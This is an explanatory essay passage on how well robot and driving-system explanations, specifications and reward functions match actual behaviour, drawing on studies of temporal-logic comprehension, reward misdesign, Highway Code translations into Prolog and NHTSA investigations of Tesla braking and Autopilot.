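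However, the explanation influenced only the usefulness score, not the feasibility estimate, so the robot could still act against its own explanation. In an invented example, the explanation raises the usefulness of "pick up the lime soda" to 0.8, but the can is half hidden and the feasibility estimate is 0.1, which gives a product of 0.08. "Pick up the cola" scores 0.1 for usefulness and 0.9 for feasibility, which gives 0.09. The robot would then pick up the cola just after giving a sensible reason for choosing lime soda.

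Written reasoning can still improve the movements. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that succeeds on 74.4% of LIBERO attempts when set to reason at length, but only 21.9% when set to reason briefly. On the longest tasks the figures are 53.2% and 2.5%. The reasoning therefore probably helps, though these results do not show that each stated reason caused the movement that followed. A third of the attempts at the longest tasks also ended because the model reached its limit of 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a model that needs so much text would be hard to use in traffic.

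Driving models that state their reasons raise the same question. Ullrich and colleagues divide awareness of a situation into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In early 2026 they judged that human drivers were still better at combining all the relevant information. In their example of a street beside a school, a model that has learned from text what happens when lessons end could supply the understanding that a list of bounding boxes leaves out.

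If such a car slows down and reports the school as the reason, an engineer could check by simulating the same scene without the school, or on a Sunday, when the school is closed. If the stated reason changes but the speed doesn't, the explanation does not reflect why the car slowed down.

Ullrich and colleagues also warn about circular reasoning when the stages of a driving system feed information back to one another. For example, if the software wrongly classified the school as closed, it might devote less processing to detecting children, detect none, and treat the lack of detections as evidence that the school was closed, and even a fluent explanation of its behaviour would repeat the error.

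### What one success leads people to expect

If a robot responds to "I spilled my drink" by bringing a sponge, most people would expect it to handle a spilled bowl of soup too. That expectation would be right for a person, but may not be for a robot. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people draw such conclusions about language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

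For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their expectations. The changes they did make were regular enough that a small language model trained on the judgements could predict fairly well which answers would cause them. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also seemed to take failure on an easy question as a sign that the model being judged would fail on a hard one, as they might with a student.

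Language models do not always fit this pattern. Llama-2, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football team but failed on an almost identical question about the same team. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

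Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can be worse in use because people may trust it with questions it cannot answer. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Someone who tries both may trust the first with arithmetic alone and the second with all three. If they ask each model equal numbers of every kind of question they trust it with, the first gets everything right and the second only two-thirds, although the second can answer everything the first can.

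To look for this effect in real models, they scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is how likely people think the model is to answer correctly, y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and α is how much a wrong answer matters relative to a right one. A person should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. On scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 ranked first of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and last at the 99% threshold (0.379).

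The model in last place scored only slightly below the best score at that threshold, which was 0.392. Nearly all the weight there falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so these scores mean that people's average confidence in a correct answer on those questions was slightly over 60% for both the best and worst models. The expectations were the small language model's predictions of what people would think, since nobody could ask participants about every pair of questions. The experiment is better evidence that people are overconfident where models fail than that larger models make this much worse.

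The study did not involve robots, and all its models are now old. But the robot tests contain the kind of gap that would mislead people who generalise in this way. Someone who has repeatedly watched an arm pick up the soup on request will naturally expect it to pick up the tomato sauce next to the soup. With π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, that expectation would have been wrong about 99% of the time. Speech could make this worse, because people may also generalise from a robot's good sentences to what its arm can do.

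### Which part of the gap has narrowed

The part of the gap that Smart and colleagues thought impossible to close has narrowed a great deal. SayCan's developers did not have to specify that a sponge is for cleaning up spills, and developers of later models no longer need to define each object in terms of pixels. The guard robot's buyer could probably now say "ladder" or "a person crouching behind crates" and get a detector that recognises most instances.

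A gap remains between what these robots know and how they move. SayCan planned almost as well in a new kitchen but moved much worse, and a vision-language-action model can use what it has learned about tomato sauce only if its training connects those words to the arm's movements. This problem is harder to notice than the old one. The guard robot's word list defined a "person" as a warm blob of a certain shape, so a buyer could read the definition and object. A trained network has no such list, and it may score almost perfectly on ordinary tests despite the problem.

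Smart and colleagues' central claim therefore still holds, but developers now have to do the matching mainly by choosing demonstrations and tests. A buyer who wants a robot that follows instructions should ask for results from pairs of instructions that call for different actions in the same scene, and count a pair as passed only if the robot gets both right. A robot that always picks up the soup would then score zero, even if the testers had worded the request for soup in many different ways.

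## Experiments on how well experts specify and foresee behaviour

Smart and colleagues claim that even very experienced developers can struggle to work out what sensors, software and learning will do together. Crashes and recalls fit that claim but are a biased sample, because nobody investigates the many systems that did what their developers expected. A fairer test would be to give experts a task with a known answer and count how often they get it right.

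"Struggle" could also mean several things. A developer may write a specification that doesn't say what she meant, or misread one that somebody else wrote. She may also write and read specifications well but still be surprised by what the running system does.

### A stop sign in Prolog

Under rule 171 of the Highway Code, drivers at a junction with a stop sign and a solid white line must stop before crossing the line, and should then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, translated this rule into Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can convert into the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then rules, and a car could query it before acting.

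| Highway Code, in short | Logical English | Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the line | a vehicle must stop behind the line at a junction | `must(A, 'stop behind the line at a junction') :-` |
| At a junction | if the vehicle is at the junction | `is_at(A, 'the junction'),` |
| With a stop sign | and the vehicle sees stop sign | `sees(A, 'stop sign'),` |
| And a solid white line | and the vehicle sees solid white line across the road | `sees(A, 'solid white line across the road').` |
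| Then wait for a safe gap | (nothing) | (nothing) |

In the Prolog column, `A` stands for any vehicle, `:-` means "if" and a comma at the end of a line means "and". The program can use this rule to conclude that a car must stop, but not to work out when it may go. Sartor and Wyner offer this only as a possible translation, and two other papers handle the rule more fully. *Mind the Gaps: Logical English, Prolog, and Multi-agent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2024) uses one rule to make the car stop and another to decide whether it may enter the junction. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) presents rule 171 as a diagram of states, in which the car must check for a safe gap before it enters the junction.

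Someone still has to define "safe gap" as a number. If pulling out takes six seconds, a car approaching at 30 mph has to be at least 80 metres away, and one approaching at 40 mph at least 107 metres.

A translation can also cover too much. Under Rule 170, a driver should give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the driver is turning into or out of. Sartor and Wyner's version doesn't mention turning or specify which road the pedestrian is crossing. Taken literally, it requires a car going straight on to give way to somebody crossing behind it.

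Sartor and Wyner also add exceptions to rule 171. They exempt emergency vehicles and any vehicle that has a "justification", which in their system can be that it is short of time. As written, a car in a hurry would not have to stop. They describe this part as work in progress, and they use a separate program to decide afterwards whether a violation deserves a penalty.

In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 Prolog rules for a program that advises a car on what it must do and what it should do. Under rule 226, drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, and may also use fog lights. Because the program labels every action "must" or "should", the Prolog version turned the permission to use fog lights into a recommendation to use them.

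Collenette and colleagues then simulated cars that used this advice. One followed all of it. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" rules and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible. It stopped at red lights and overtook safely, but stayed in the overtaking lane afterwards and turned in front of oncoming traffic.

One of the "must" rules is to drive with consideration for others, but the car could not follow it because nobody had defined consideration in terms of lanes and distances. The "should" rules, which the car ignored, explain much of what "considerate" means in practice.

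None of these papers involved testing people. They give examples of specialists translating rules with plenty of time, and show that a rule's meaning can change even then, but they don't measure how often this happens. They also leave out the step of matching words to sensor data, which the guard robot needed. Sartor and Wyner, like Collenette and colleagues, assume that a stop sign is present whenever the car reports one.

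### Judging whether a rule is enough

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa also wrote a rule for roadside cameras. Under this rule, a vehicle may have broken the law on entering a junction if its light is red and it has not stopped. Unless it watches only the junction itself, a camera following this rule will also report a car that is still braking towards the line. Readers can miss this problem if they consider only the case the rule brings to mind, rather than every case it covers.

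Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can do this with signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. They quote this formula from earlier research as a simple case:

φ = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where

- φ₁ = G[470, 491] (z < 1.69)
- φ₂ = G[473, 490] (v_y ≥ 3.31)
- φ₃ = F[473, 491] (y < 10.54)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every moment in this interval", and F means "at some moment in this interval". The letters y and z are presumably positions, and v_y a velocity.

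In words, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v_y must be at least 3.31 from time 473 to time 490. If z does not stay below 1.69, then y must be below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. A single moment with z at or above 1.69 is enough to make ¬φ₁ true, though a hasty reader might think z has to stay above 1.69 throughout.

Siu and colleagues' experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it fetches a flag and brings it home without running into a red player, and the red players never move. Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. Each case had a starting position and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If they thought not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plans that met it would lose. They also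 rated their confidence.

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and people from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. They all received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and earned extra money for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

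The participants scored slightly below 15 out of 30, which is what a person would average by answering "valid" every time, since half of the 60 specifications were valid. Guessing among the three answers would give about 10.

They did lean towards answering "valid". More often than not, they were right when a specification guaranteed a win and wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. Approving an invalid specification is the worse mistake for safety, because the specification permits the outcome it should prevent.

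Participants saw the raw formula in some cases, an indented English version in others and a decision tree in the rest. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their scores. Readers of Logical English may likewise understand every word of a rule and still not see what it allows.

### Whether training helped

People who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the link was weak. The rank correlation was 0.28, so familiarity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's ranking. Scores varied a good deal even among the 13 people in the most familiar group. They were also very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be of much use.

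For anyone who relies on expert review, the confidence result may matter more than the scores. The experts' hesitation would not have helped a manager identify the cases they got wrong and send those for a second opinion.

The experiment did not test the effect of training. Participants rated their own familiarity, and the researchers lowered a rating when the participant's explanation didn't support it. People who choose to study logic may also have been better at such puzzles before they studied it. Siu and colleagues add that experts in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand and may need different practice to do it well, more like an auditor's.

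Earlier studies that they summarise had similar results. Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, sometimes relied on the shortcuts people use in ordinary conversation. Years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols, 79% of those about logical implications and 63% of those about incomplete operations.

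Greenman and colleagues showed students and researchers one sequence of events and asked whether it satisfied a formula. The participants did better than the people in the capture-the-flag study, but their task was easier because they had only two answers to choose from and did not have to imagine every possible sequence. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and again found that people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

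The game is very different from a factory or a road, and software could search its small grid for losing plans much more reliably than a person could. Siu and colleagues decline to apply the 45% figure to real robots. But their specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and they say that almost any mobile robot would need longer ones.

Their criticism of other researchers is also well founded. They found 25 papers on temporal logic that claimed people could interpret the specifications, but no one other than the papers' own authors had tried.

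### Rewards that add up to the wrong thing

Developers of learning systems often write a reward function instead of rules. A reward function gives the system a number at each step, based on the situation and what the system does. Reinforcement learning changes the system's behaviour to maximise the total of these numbers over a whole run.

Numbers that look sensible one at a time can produce the wrong behaviour, because only the total counts. Researchers have studied this in a small world called Hungry-Thirsty. *LiveTune* (2023) describes it as a four-by-four grid that an agent moves around, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible.

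Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for each step when the agent has just eaten, 0.65 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is thirsty. These rewards rank the states correctly, since eating is best and thirst prevents eating. The table compares two ways of behaving, using averages calculated from the rules above, ignoring obstacles.

| Over 200 steps | Food 3 steps from water | Food 6 steps from water |
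|---|---|---|
| Going back and forth: steps fed | 106 | 68 |
| Going back and forth: steps hungry but not thirsty | 40 | 60 |
| Going back and forth: total reward | 132 | 107 |
| Staying at the water and never eating: total reward | 118 | 118 |

When the food is in a neighbouring corner, the agent gets more reward by feeding itself, but when the food is in the opposite corner, it gets more by standing at the water and starving. A designer who tested only the first layout would not notice the problem. According to *LiveTune*, poor reward functions in this world often come from wrong assumptions about the relative positions of the food and water.

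Booth and colleagues (2023) watched reinforcement-learning practitioners design rewards by trial and error, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites their work as showing that practitioners struggle with reward design in the Hungry-Thirsty world. In the later study, which used a modified version of that world, 11 self-described practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions to suit another person's preferences, with and without a new measure to help them. The study was a small test of an aid to choosing rewards and does not show how well people write them.

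### Driving rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards that experts had written. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail, often writing to the authors for information missing from the papers.

One of their checks compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

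One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator. Knox and colleagues assume a trip of one kilometre, a speed of 60 km/h, and a crash that wrecks the car and leaves it entirely in the other lane.

| Part of the reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each metre of progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained | 3 | 0 | 3 |
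| −0.00002 for total collision damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 for being entirely in the other lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

With these figures, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre, and the penalty for being in the wrong lane is 100,000 times larger than the penalty for wrecking the car.

The completed trip still scores highest, so a car that learned perfectly from this reward would try not to crash. The flaw appears when the car cannot be sure of arriving. Knox and colleagues measure it by finding the probability of success, p, at which a reward makes driving and staying parked equally good:

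G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. No such p exists with the CARLA figures, because driving gives a higher G than parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

The equation can also be used to find how large the crash penalty would have to be. If people wanted a car to stay parked unless it crashed on fewer than one trip in 10,000, setting p to 0.9999 gives a penalty of about ten million. Few designers would arrive at that number by judging how bad a crash feels compared with a metre of progress.

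The two rewards that passed the first check did badly on this one. Under the more cautious of them, driving scores higher than parking once the car averages slightly more than a kilometre per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that this would permit a crash rate 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

Knox and colleagues were confident that rewards in 13 of the 19 papers also scored how the car drove instead of what its driving achieved. One reward, for example, subtracted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

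There are arguments in defence of these rewards. A heavy crash penalty early in training can teach a car that the safest policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves. One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, in which crashes injure nobody. The others were for research in simulation, and their designers may never have meant them to decide whether a car should set off at all. The totals also depend on assumptions about speed and distance, although most changes to those assumptions would not close a gap as wide as 501 to 0.

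The review is still good evidence that specialists publish reward functions that misstate an obvious preference. It included no beginners, so it cannot show whether specialists do this more or less often than beginners.

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They chose some numbers, trained a car, watched what it did and changed the numbers until they were satisfied. This may have been because they couldn't predict what a reward would produce, although trial and error is easy in a simulator and may be quicker than thinking. Trial and error can also produce a reward that suits only the conditions in which the designer watched the car, as with the food in the neighbouring corner.

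### What users do not think to mention

The person who writes the specification often isn't the one who knows the job. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, argue that end-users leave out whatever they would expect another person to know. For example, a person fetching something from a room where a baby is sleeping will move quietly without being told, but a robot needs that as an explicit constraint. Experts leave out even more, because with practice much of their skill becomes automatic and they stop noticing it.

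To bring these expectations out, Leahy and Siu adapt an interview method from the design of training courses, and call the result robot task analysis:

1. The expert describes the task in three to six steps and says which ones take the most thought. For a robot, the interviewer also asks about the physical and sensory parts, which nobody would explain to a human trainee.
2. The interviewer asks how the expert makes decisions during the task, and what she needs to know to make them.
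3. The expert talks through a difficult scenario. Because she will still leave things out, the developers should also watch her at work.
4. The developers draw up a table with people's expectations down one side and the parts of the robot along the other, and discuss the places where they conflict.

For example, people expect others to move smoothly, but a common type of path-planning software produces jagged paths. The table would show developers this conflict before users saw the robot move jerkily, so the developers could smooth the paths. In other cases, developers might keep the odd behaviour and explain it. A robot searching for something may follow a route that looks inefficient but gives it the best chance of success, and users who know the reason are less likely to reject it.

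Leahy and Siu's method is plausible, and it addresses finding out what end-users need, a step that Grimm and colleagues left to others. But Leahy and Siu report no interviews and leave testing the method to future work. They fill in part of a table for a self-driving car and say that it produced nothing new. Their paper argues that users and roboticists misunderstand each other, but it doesn't measure how often they do or whether the interviews help.

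Afzal and colleagues (2020) studied why robot developers find their systems hard to test. The developers' accounts help in deciding what to improve, but they do not measure skill, because a developer may predict her robot well despite finding testing hard, or may find it easy and be overconfident, like the experts in the capture-the-flag study.

### The prediction nobody asked for

Of these studies, only Siu and colleagues' directly compares people with more and less expertise on a task that has a right answer. The experts did somewhat better, though not well, and they could not tell which of their answers were wrong. That study tested reading specifications, while the evidence on writing them comes from finished work, such as the driving rewards and the Highway Code translations. Specialists made errors in that work, but nobody gave novices the same job.

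None of the studies asked developers to predict what a trained system would do before they saw it run, though Smart and colleagues' claim is mainly about this ability. The capture-the-flag task comes closest, since participants had to work out what a specification would permit. But they could read the whole specification, whereas the developer of a trained network has only its training data, its test results and her experience of similar networks.

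An experiment on this would not be hard to design. Developers could train a robot, set aside 100 scenarios and write down which ones they expect it to fail. People who had never worked on robots could make the same predictions after watching a few videos of it. Overall accuracy would be a poor score, though. If the robot fails in 10 scenarios, someone who always predicts success is right 90% of the time without foreseeing a single failure. A developer who correctly picks out 6 of the 10 failures, but wrongly expects 8 more, is right only 88% of the time but has made much more useful predictions. The researchers would therefore have to score failures and successes separately, as Siu and colleagues did with valid and invalid specifications to find the bias towards "valid".

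How well experts foresee failures would matter in court. If developers could foresee most failures, ordinary negligence law would cover many more cases than Smart and colleagues suppose, and their education theory would be less necessary. If experts predicted failures no better than people who had watched a few videos, a company could not defend itself by saying that its best engineers had examined the system and expected no trouble.

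## Drivers explaining why their own cars brake and steer as they do

Partly automated cars steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. On every trip, owners of these cars have to predict what a trained system will do so they can judge when to take over. They need some idea of how the car works, but they usually have little to go on except what they have seen it do.

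Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 drivers in the United States about their own explanations of how their cars behave. Researchers call these folk theories, informal accounts of how something works based on experience rather than technical knowledge. Twelve drove Teslas, two drove Polestars, one a Chevrolet and one a Mitsubishi, and all had owned their cars for at least six months. Thirteen were men, and Perry and Ammari recruited partly through social media and at charging stations. The interviews therefore show what kinds of theory drivers form but not how common each one is.

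### Braking for nothing

Several drivers described phantom braking, in which the car slows suddenly for no visible reason. A Tesla owner in California said hers had done it at 75 mph with traffic behind her, and she suspected that the shadows of overpasses were the cause. Another, in Washington State, wondered whether the front camera was producing an optical illusion of a hole in the road, but said he hadn't really figured it out.

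NHTSA investigated this behaviour for more than four years in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. When it opened the case in February 2022, it had received 354 complaints in nine months, according to the *ODI Resume* (2022), a summary by its Office of Defects Investigation. By 4 May it had received 758, according to its letter to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022). When it closed the case on 29 June 2026, it had received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 reports from Tesla. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists a total of 25,900 after removing duplicates, and no crashes or injuries.

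The same summary lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If these cover all the reports, each of these cars had about seven reports on average, and together they make up only about one in 200 of the 695,000 cars under investigation. The true share of affected cars is probably higher, because many owners never report anything.

Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, which fits the Californian driver's theory. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Shadows don't affect radar, so a car without it would have one fewer way to check that the road was clear. But NHTSA did not identify a cause. Drivers have no reason to report all the shadows their cars crossed without braking, and radar also produces false alarms, such as those from reflections off manhole covers.

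The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. If the driver behind took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked in the same way, the gap between the cars would shrink by about 7 to 13 metres, which is the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. At 75 mph, a car following one second behind is 34 metres back, so it would have enough room. This helps explain why thousands of incidents led to no known collision. But the calculation assumes a dry road. A driver in North Carolina told Perry and Ammari that he trusted his Tesla less in snow, because it braked harder than a person would and could lose its grip.

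In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at phantom braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints had also tended to come in when phantom braking was in the news, and the figures exclude cars from later model years. NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers when it announced on 2 July that it was closing its investigation, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency adds that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

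### Following a line under a barrier

Drivers had a clearer idea of what went wrong at roadworks. One Tesla owner described a site where the painted line ran up against a concrete barrier and in places under it. He had to grab the wheel and steer away, and he advised taking control whenever the lines go under the barrier. The driver who suspected shadows said her car had trouble where construction had removed the markings, and would often hand control back to her. The Mitsubishi owner also thought his car switched off its steering when it lost the lines.

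The theory that these cars steer by painted lines fits what they did, and it helps a driver know when to be careful. But the two situations at the roadworks were different. The software could at least detect that it had nothing to follow where the markings were gone. When the line ran under the barrier, the camera may have detected it correctly, and the mistake was to treat it as the edge of a usable lane. Nothing would then prompt the car to return control to the driver, because its measurements would show no problem.

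Drivers also had theories about other odd behaviour. The last column of this table compares them with how such systems generally work.

| What the car did | The driver's explanation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Swerved round a deer but drove through large boxes and potholes | It avoids only certain kinds of object | Well, because perception software often reports only the categories on its list |
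| Stopped on crowded streets and would not move | It senses too many things at once | Partly, because a planner that must avoid everyone may find no clear path, even if nothing is overloaded |
| Worked badly in fog | Its sensors depend on light | Well, because fog obscures what a camera can record |
| Could not keep going on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota | It needs constant input | Doubtful, because holding a lane and a speed doesn't require other traffic, though worn markings could be a problem |

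A driver's theory can be wrong about the mechanism and still be useful. The driver should take over on the crowded streets whichever explanation of the car's behaviour there is right. The theory about empty roads could mislead him, because it implies that the car will steer better in heavier traffic, when the real trouble may be worn paint.

### Rules that an update can overturn

Drivers based their rules for using the system on their theories about it. One switched it off among holiday crowds, and another took over at complicated junctions. The man who suspected an optical illusion said he was always a hundredth of a second away from grabbing the wheel, which he found exhausting. He also said that on the highway you could "sing and dance and eat dinner", as long as you held the wheel and watched the road.

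Some drivers changed the settings instead. The Californian set her car to follow as closely as it could, because other drivers would otherwise cut in front of her. She then read a news report of a crash that Tesla had blamed on a driver's use of that setting. She used some features less afterwards but still thought local traffic made the setting necessary.

These rules may stop working when the software changes. Someone who had learned by January 2022 that her Tesla braked for shadows might have found by April that it no longer did, and she couldn't have worked out why from anything on the road. Perry and Ammari suspect that updates explain why phantom braking seemed to come in waves, but their evidence is one driver's remark about "the latest bout". The only driver who clearly linked a change to an update was pleased with it. His car used to jerk at the gravel road to his home, and he kept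 pressing a button that sent a recording to the engineers. After an update eventually came, the car handled the road better, but he couldn't tell whether his recordings had contributed.

In the complaints to NHTSA, drivers typically responded to phantom braking by pressing the accelerator. This is sensible if nothing is there, but after repeated false alarms it can become a habit. The driver may then override the car when it brakes for a pedestrian she hasn't noticed. This would hold back the braking, much as Uber's software did when it delayed the brakes for a second to guard against false alarms.

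### What a warning would have to contain

Smart and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as their example of a warning failure. It is simpler than the systems most of these drivers used, and it only measures a distance, though drivers may think it knows when to slow. Its time-of-flight sensor sends out a pulse and times the echo. If a light pulse returns after a third of a microsecond, the object is 50 metres away, because light travels the 100 metres there and back in that time. The software then adjusts the car's speed to keep the gap the driver has chosen.

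Suppose a lorry is carrying pipes that stick out three metres behind it and are too thin for the following car's sensor to detect. When the car is 20 metres behind the lorry, it is 17 metres from the pipes, which does no harm. In a queue, where the gap to the lorry shrinks to three metres, the car touches the pipes while its sensor still measures a safe distance.

People made a similar mistake about older cruise control, which only holds a set speed. Smart and colleagues mention countless stories of drivers who expected it to handle a crowded road. Those drivers would have discovered their error at the first slow car. With adaptive cruise control, drivers can stay mistaken through months of ordinary traffic, because the car keeps slowing when it should.

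This driver needs to know what to look for (a load that sticks out), what the car will do (follow the lorry as if the load weren't there) and what she should do (keep the distance herself). A general notice that the system may not work in all conditions would be true but wouldn't tell her any of this. She also needs to know it at the right time. Smart and colleagues agree with the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith that carmakers must communicate a system's limits while it is running as well as in the manual. If an update changes those limits, the carmaker would have to explain them again.

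A car can give a specific warning in real time only about a problem it can detect. If its sensor misses the pipes, it cannot warn anyone about them. The carmaker would have to teach drivers about such loads in advance and rely on them to remember.

### Control returned at the last second

When an automated system does detect a problem, it often returns control to the driver. The Californian had read that Tesla's Autopilot tends to disengage just before a crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) on crashes at emergency scenes and roadworks supports this. In 16 such crashes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car on average less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact.

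A driver at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g needs about 105 metres to stop. The car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds at its original speed. If she gets control less than a second before impact, she will hit the obstacle before she touches the brake.

The driver has to watch the road the whole time, but the automation gives her less reason to. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examines how long the hazard was visible in 109 frontal crashes involving Autopilot. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Holding the wheel did not prove that a driver was paying attention. In the 11 emergency-scene crashes with suitable data, every driver's hands were on the wheel,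 and none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. These are all crashes, so they don't show how often drivers caught a failure in time.

NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It thought the name contributed to this gap, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist". Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to improve the controls meant to keep drivers attentive.

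One of the drivers interviewed, a Tesla owner in Washington State, said her car had never handed control back to her for no reason, only when it lacked the right input. It would be dangerous to conclude that a car that has not handed back control can still sense the road properly. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on crashes in poor visibility covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which relies entirely on cameras. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect conditions such as glare, or gave no alert, until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million cars, to a more advanced stage.

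Drivers can also take over without meaning to. The man who found supervising exhausting rested his elbow on the armrest to keep a steady pull on the wheel, so the car would register his presence. If he flinched and gripped the wheel, he suddenly had to steer the car himself. In its detailed review, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. Because the car holds its speed, a driver may not notice that it has stopped steering.

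Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer a little, pausing lane-centring and then resuming it automatically. Their designers had built them around what drivers naturally do, which makes a warning about small steering movements less necessary.

### Planning what people expect

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, turn this idea into a calculation. They call a plan explicable if it is close to the plan an observer expects. Their aim is to find the plan π with the lowest value of

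cost(π) + distance(π, expected plan).

The expected plan comes from a model of what people think the robot can do, which may differ from what it can really do. Kulkarni and colleagues compare plans by which actions they share, how one action prepares for the next, and how well the situations match at each step.

In one of their examples, a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Suppose a passenger expects it to indicate, then turn, then park. Both plans contain the same three actions, so the distance based on shared actions is 1 − 3/3 = 0, even though the order differs. If each situation consists of the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the two plans match only at the last of the three steps, so the distance based on situations is 2/3.

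To relate these distances to human judgement, Kulkarni and colleagues had people label each action in a plan as explicable or not. In the parking example, two of the three actions are labelled explicable, so the plan scores 0.67. The researchers then fitted a function that predicts the scores from the distances, and used it to guide the planner's search. They tested the method on a simulated car and a physical delivery robot, with user studies for both. The scores used for fitting reflect whether people found the actions understandable, not whether the actions were safe.

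When a car changes lanes, a sharp move may be the best choice given its sensing and steering, but look reckless to a passenger. In an invented example, the sharp move has a cost of 5 and a distance of 2 from what the passenger expects, and a gradual move has a cost of 6 and a distance of 0.5. The gradual move is better because its total is 6.5, compared with 7 for the sharp one. If a fast car coming up behind raises the cost of the gradual move to 8, its total rises to 8.5 and the sharp move becomes the better choice.

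That result depends on the scale. If an engineer divided all the costs by ten, the gradual move would score better even with the fast car approaching, 1.3 against 2.5. The search that Kulkarni and colleagues use also rejects any plan above a maximum cost, which somebody has to choose. In effect, the engineer is deciding how much extra risk or delay to accept for a manoeuvre that looks normal.

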